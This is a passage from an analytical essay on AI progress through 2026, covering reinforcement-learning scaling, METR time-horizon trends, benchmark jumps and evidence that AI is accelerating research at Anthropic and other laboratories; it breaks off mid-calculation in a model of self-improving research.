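Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues think that the later stages of training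 have since begun to match and overtake pre-training in compute. If so, the period when reinforcement learning could grow tenfold with little effect on the total is already ending, as Ord expected.

Epoch AI considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the lines are based on few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, although the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to use its reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost.

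Epoch AI also objects that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. This is a good reply to the claim that the cost burden will last, but it doesn't reduce costs for the first model that can do something new. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that the developer has to pay for them.

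Training can shorten the thinking as well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, so some of the early thinking was evidently unnecessary. It then improved further by lengthening its solutions again.

Meta and Microsoft AI both present log-linear gains as a success. The gains are an engineering success, because large reinforcement learning runs are prone to instability, but they are a weaker reply to Ord than they seem. He also assumed a log-linear curve, on which each equal improvement requires ten times as much compute as the one before, and his conclusion depends on the slope of that curve.

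A better objection is that the slope depends on the base model, which developers improve at the same time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models that were trained on human chess games, then taught to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more games improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose as total compute increased, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

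If frontier models behave in the same way, it makes sense to scale up pre-training and reinforcement learning together, and asking what a million times more reinforcement learning would do for today's base model isn't very informative. Whether they do is very uncertain, since the largest chess model had only a billion parameters. A language model of the same size, trained on mathematics, showed the same link between pre-training and later gains, but Shen and colleagues didn't test how best to divide compute between the two stages for that model.

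Ord is probably right that the growth from a tiny base can't be repeated and that progress on the hardest tasks will keep requiring more computation per use. The 10,000-fold figure is much less certain. It comes from an early recipe on one competition, and both the algorithms and the base models have since changed.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers often use pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. If the base model catches up with the RL-trained model when it gets enough attempts, the ability was probably there before the training.

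Training can improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If the trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

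Cheng, Huang and colleagues often saw this pattern, especially in mathematics, when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their finding agrees with an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. But the pattern isn't universal. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Meta also reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose on Muse Spark's training tasks.

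Cheng, Huang and colleagues then looked at how the Qwen model reached its answers. Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs directly, while the trained model usually used a faster binary search.

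The base model may still have had this strategy before training. If it used the strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often existing strategies are used can raise or lower pass@N. So a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that training created a new strategy.

In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models. The models learned to consider more alternatives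 but not to look much further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

Calling an ability "existing" can be misleading when a task has many steps. If a proof takes 40 steps and the base model chooses a workable step half the time, it would finish the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raised the rate at each step to 95%, it would finish about 13% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but it had almost no chance of producing the whole proof. The evidence so far fits this account better than either extreme. It suggests that training mostly changes the odds of things the model can already do, and that on long or difficult tasks this can be enough to give it an ability it didn't have in practice.

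### Work that cannot be checked automatically

Gains on one set of problems don't always carry over to others, even within mathematics. In Khatri and colleagues' study, runs with small batches kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection after their scores on separate benchmarks stopped rising. Larger batches avoided this, and longer answers and bigger models also seemed to help skills carry over.

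Reinforcement learning in one subject has mixed effects on performance in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used it to train Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task. They suggest that training strengthens whichever strategies work on the practice problems, which helps on tasks that need the same strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones. Supervised fine-tuning usually did more damage outside mathematics, though the fine-tuned Qwen model beat both reinforcement-trained Qwen models on GPQA Diamond. These were short runs on fairly small models, so they don't show how far skills spread after training on the much wider range of tasks that frontier laboratories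 use.

Meta's result is more encouraging. Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen in training. But those tasks measure accuracy, as do nearly all the benchmarks in this research, so the result provides little evidence about work with no agreed right answer. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had gained little at writing fiction, so skill in mathematics may not carry over to everything.

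Laboratories therefore try to create rewards for such work. DeepSeek's V4 judges its own answers against written criteria, and Microsoft AI trained one of its three specialist models for helpfulness and safety, with human preferences as one of the training signals. These methods extend reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code, but they also make training depend on the judge, and more compute won't fix a judge that rewards the wrong things.

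## Whether new recipes bring jumps or steady progress

If a new training recipe suddenly made models better, their measured ability would jump or start rising faster around the time it was introduced, without a similar change in training compute. Checking for this requires comparing, by date, the compute developers used, the changes they made to the recipe, and how well their models performed.

### Training compute since 2020

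Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026). That is about 2.2× every six months, compared with central estimates of 1.7× to 4.5× for recipes, so compute and recipes have contributed amounts of the same order of magnitude. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 1,500 times GPT-3's.

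Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so compute grows about 5.2× a year. Part of the extra spending has paid for longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4× a year and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that frontier models should reach around 2027. A long run also can't use what researchers discover after it starts. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect shorter runs, and guesses that compute will grow about 3.5× a year. Dividing Epoch AI's 5× annual growth by the 1.4× from longer runs gives almost the same figure.

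The table below shows the compute trend alongside the time horizons of five models. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes 50% of the time. The first four horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The compute column follows the 5× trend line from March 2023, not each model's actual compute.

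| Date | Compute trend | Model and known recipe | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1× | GPT-4: pre-training, then human preferences | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | 17× | o1, full version: reinforcement learning for long reasoning | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | 49× | GPT-5: more post-training, on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | 110× | Claude Opus 4.6: mostly undisclosed | 12 hours |
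| September 2026 | 280× | GPT-6 Astra: mostly undisclosed | About a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 600-fold while the compute trend grew 280-fold. These figures alone don't show that compute explained nearly all of the horizon's growth, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear to track each other, and individual models have deviated widely from the compute trend.

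### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 departed furthest from the pattern of earlier GPT generations, each of which was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's shift towards post-training a smaller model.

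So a developer can release a better model after using less compute, which would be very hard to explain if the recipe had stayed the same. The case doesn't support the further conclusion, which many people drew, that scaling up pre-training had stopped working. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much improvement that should have brought. Meta released them within eight months, so their recipes should differ little, and the relation between their compute and scores should mostly reflect scale. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that relation predicts.

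GPT-4.5 disappointed because a cheaper alternative was already available. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI probably hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because the model's size made that inconvenient. The comparison therefore sets a large model with little reinforcement learning against a smaller one that had a lot and also generates long reasoning before it answers. Because compute figures aren't available for either model, nobody can convert the difference between them into a compute-equivalent gain.

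The same pattern held across the industry that year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that since about the start of the year, the best scores had risen from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from over 100 fields, and from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. These gains came largely without larger training runs. If that is right, new recipes sustained progress when compute alone would have delivered less. A chart of ability wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't show how much progress would have slowed without them.

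### The bend in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an ability a, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))).

A computer finds the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability, so old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones can share a scale.

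Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' index scores and found that the scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the slopes as 8.2 and 15.5, and a copy of Epoch AI's trends page on Longterm Wiki gives a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the recent pace. The earlier slope is less certain because the data go back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Errors in those scores would change the size of the estimated acceleration.

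Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The growth rate of training compute didn't change at the time, so a recipe change is the obvious candidate. But OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, five months after the fitted break, so either the break is dated imprecisely or other improvements had already begun to speed up progress.

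Epoch AI's dashboard reports a gain of 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The gap exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because laboratories moved their best work to reasoning models and the others probably fell behind partly through neglect.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR starts by finding out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. For most tasks it then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent gets six attempts at each task, and METR checks the results for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time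 and h the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

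METR first reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured again. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI sees a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024, which is closer to o1's release than the break in Epoch's own index.

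Some of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models had not changed.

Time-horizon units may also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This strengthens the case for a real acceleration, because models took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cover almost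 all of the easy stretch, and then about a year to cover the harder stretch from 40 minutes to about 5 hours.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then understate the difficulty of those tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

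By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published results from a harder set of tasks, which adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is 3.2× in six months and about 10× in a year.

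The doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the original seven, but it doesn't show that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was already shorter, at 89 days, though the tasks have changed since then and the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. The longest horizons are also poorly measured. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates as well.

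Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

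This is probably because reinforcement learning has little clear feedback to learn from here. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may disagree even then. Recipe changes may still improve judgment, but METR has too few tasks that test it to measure how fast it is improving, so a jump could easily go unnoticed.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

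The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks that the benchmarks have badly misled people. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that the length of task models can handle with 80% reliability, known as their 80% horizon, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

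METR had already noted that its timings come from people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If so, a task that METR counts as ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

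A second reply concerns the growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That horizon doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16.

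Two ranges are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, the 80% figures agree with Naam's figure and help explain why people can look at the same company and disagree about how fast AI is improving. Success at OpenAI depends only weakly on a task's length and more on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. When failures have little to do with length, an 80% horizon stays short even while models learn to do much longer jobs.

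OpenAI's figures could also understate progress, because researchers hand over more ambitious work as they come to trust the agents. But in an earlier report, from September, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job one can safely hand over. But his evidence doesn't show that the benchmark gains are unreal, since success on the longer tasks at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months.

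### Sudden gains on single tests

The most dramatic jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve all its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the models.

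It's hard to tell how much of this came from training. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can add 30 points without any change to its parameters. Using the standard set-up removes that difference, but the models may have reached 70% to 79% because they reason better in general, because they think for longer, or because their developers trained them on similar puzzles once the test was public. Training on similar puzzles would also be a recipe change, but with much narrower benefits.

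*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* helps to narrow this down by measuring what the model can do without a chain of thought, the text in which a model normally works through a problem. Astra's 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because it solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached 30 minutes roughly three years early. It did far better on tasks that take several steps in sequence, including the two earlier ARC-AGI tests.

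Longer written thinking can't explain that result, so most of the gain must come from training or from the size and design of the model. The result also fits OpenAI's figures, in which pre-training loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show whether a new recipe or more compute caused most of the gain.

The same model looks much less exceptional on a broad measure. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-point gap between the two OpenAI models equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. An index averages over many skills, which rarely all improve at once.

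### From discovery to release and copies

A method appears on a capability chart only when a model that uses it is released, which may be long after the method was discovered. OpenAI hasn't said when it discovered the method behind o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that the company had renamed the project Strawberry. If Q* was an early form of o1's method, at least ten months passed between the discovery and the preview of o1 in September 2024.

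Rivals needed less time. DeepSeek published R1 and its training method in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. The work was partly DeepSeek's own, because it had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024, before o1 existed. But the preview showed everyone that the approach worked, which is valuable to know when most ideas fail. DeepSeek took longer, nine months, to follow Moonshot in using the Muon optimizer for a very large model, probably because a lab has to wait for a new pre-training run to change optimizers. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities in general to become widely available in less than a year.

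A reasonable guess is that a major method takes about a year to go from discovery to release, and that rivals have it four to nine months after that. The guess is based on only a few cases, and laboratories have reasons to hide their failures as well as their discoveries. If it is right, much of the ability of a model released today may come from ideas that are more than a year old, even if the model's recipe is only months old.

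### When a new recipe bends the trend

Suppose that compute grows 5× a year and recipes normally improve 3×, so that effective compute grows 15×. A change with a compute-equivalent gain of G is then worth

ln G / ln 15

years of ordinary progress. For a gain of 1.2×, the kind that Amodei described as most common, that is 25 days. Kimi K3's new architecture, data and training methods, with an estimated gain of 2.5×, were worth about four months, and the roughly 9× gain from o1 was worth almost ten.

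Measurement error hides most of these changes. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, which is more than four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Even the effect of K3's redesign would be hard to distinguish from measurement error in one model's horizon. So a recipe can change substantially in six months while the trend stays straight. The trend depends on such changes, because without them effective compute would grow only 5× a year.

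The gains from a big discovery can also arrive gradually. After o1, developers kept giving reinforcement learning more compute, longer tasks and new kinds of environment. Redwood Research observed in 2025 that METR's trend had stayed surprisingly smooth while the source of the gains shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A single improvement raises the trend line once, and progress then continues at its old rate. The rate increases only if developers can keep building on the improvement.

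With only a few models, it is hard to tell a one-time jump in capability from a faster rate of progress, as with Anthropic's internal capability index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, a new and larger family of models, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks scores from unreleased models rule this out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

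Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, from 8 to 15 points a year, and has kept the faster pace for more than two years, too long for a one-time jump to explain. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then growth in effective compute rose from 15× to about 160× a year. Compute itself still supplies only 5× of that, so recipes and longer thinking would together have to supply about 32×. This is above Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year for all training, though within his range of 2× to 50×. It is also about ten times the old pace of 3×, so keeping the index rising at its present rate would take another gain roughly the size of o1's every year.

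## AI systems helping to find new recipes

Finding another gain the size of o1's every year would be hard for human researchers alone. But AI models now write much of the code at the leading laboratories, run experiments and suggest changes. If this work produces a better recipe, the next model will be better and can help find the recipe after that. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human help. No laboratory has reached that point, but researchers already use current models to help build the next ones.

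### What models and people do at each step

People still make the most important decisions about which training recipes to try. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

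The next step is to turn the idea into code, and models now do most of this work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the work instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced eight times as many lines per day as in earlier years, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The more important effect may be that researchers test ideas they would once have skipped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people now try far more of the experiments that used to take a day or two each to implement.

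Models are also good at making existing code faster. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. These speedups were measured on the test code, not on Anthropic's real training runs. On the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already optimised heavily, Prime Intellect's agents gained only 2%. Such gains probably depend largely on how inefficient the starting code is.

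Running experiments is partly automated. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, so people still step in often. People also have to judge the results, including whether a gain in a small model will also appear in a large one. This judgment resembles the work that METR found models worst at, such as designing useful evaluations.

Finally, the laboratory commits chips to a large training run, which takes weeks or months whether a person or an AI system had the idea. Staff can use the finished model long before the public can. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders who judge the loop from public models therefore see an earlier stage of it.

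### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and Anthropic's own measurements of how efficient its pre-training and reinforcement learning had become. They didn't try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

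The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

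METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace had doubled, for example, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

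Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show rivals how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely heavily on trust in accepting METR's public case.

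The 1.9× figure is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the result ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4×. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

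Two further problems could make the acceleration look too large. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly during the comparison period, which would make even an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The index also consists of easily checked tasks, which reinforcement learning improves most. A laboratory that shifted more effort to reinforcement learning could double its rate of progress on the index without doubling it on research judgment or writing. However, METR notes that some growth rates seem to have increased further recently, and that AECI has sometimes understated progress in real-world impact.

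Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, as in METR's 2025 trial, where experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

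Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates depend on Anthropic's data.

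Whether the rate of progress has slightly less or slightly more than doubled matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. But Cotra's reading could be premature, because the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier period, while METR compared it with a period that may have been slow.

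Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, and AI is probably an important cause, but the evidence doesn't establish a doubling with much precision. The report still changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt has since said he was "seriously wrong".

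### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both deep learning and alignment (Head Topics, *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*). The company's pre-training loss has fallen faster this year, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits automation with only a smaller part of that.

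Pachocki's figure covers the loss of base models, while METR's 80% for Anthropic covers progress on a broad index that includes the effects of post-training, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Automation may help more in post-training, where many experiments are cheaper and produce results sooner. The companies may also count differently, since an idea that a person had and an AI implemented could be credited to either.

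Google has disclosed less. Logan Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He gave no measurement comparable with the other two. AI generated about half of Google's new code, according to figures from earlier in 2026, but the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast research is moving.

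### How much faster researchers would have to be

If the pace of progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, better recipes have to account for the whole increase. If compute grows 5× a year and recipes improve 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Capability seems to follow a logarithmic scale, so doubling the pace means increasing effective compute by 15², or 225×, a year. Compute still contributes 5×, so recipes must contribute 45× instead of 3×, which is about 3.5 times as fast on the same scale. If recipes were already improving 10× a year, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra gets a similar figure, 2.5 to 3.

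Researchers' labour would have to speed up by even more, because they also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally:

pace of recipe improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Tripling the pace takes nine times the labour if experiment compute stays the same. Cotra estimates the required speed-up at 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She raises her guess to perhaps 10 because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

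That is close to the 12× in the Slack polls, but the match is weak confirmation because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's result depends on an exponent of one half that she chose for simplicity. A tenfold speed-up is also a much stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up would be as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Earlier in 2026 it considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

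If recipes at Anthropic improve 45× a year, they are improving faster than nearly every central estimate of progress before 2026. That is possible, but the gap is another reason to suspect that part of the rise on the index comes from longer thinking or from training on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

### When the loop speeds itself up

AI could double the speed of research without causing any further acceleration. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though new ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a parameter called the returns to research, r. In software research, doubling the total effort ever spent multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r, so if r is 2, the software becomes four times as efficient.

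Forethought simulates the loop with the number of chips held fixed. AI does all the research, so software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research labour. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as much labour is available to supply it. The time for each doubling changes by a factor of

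2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

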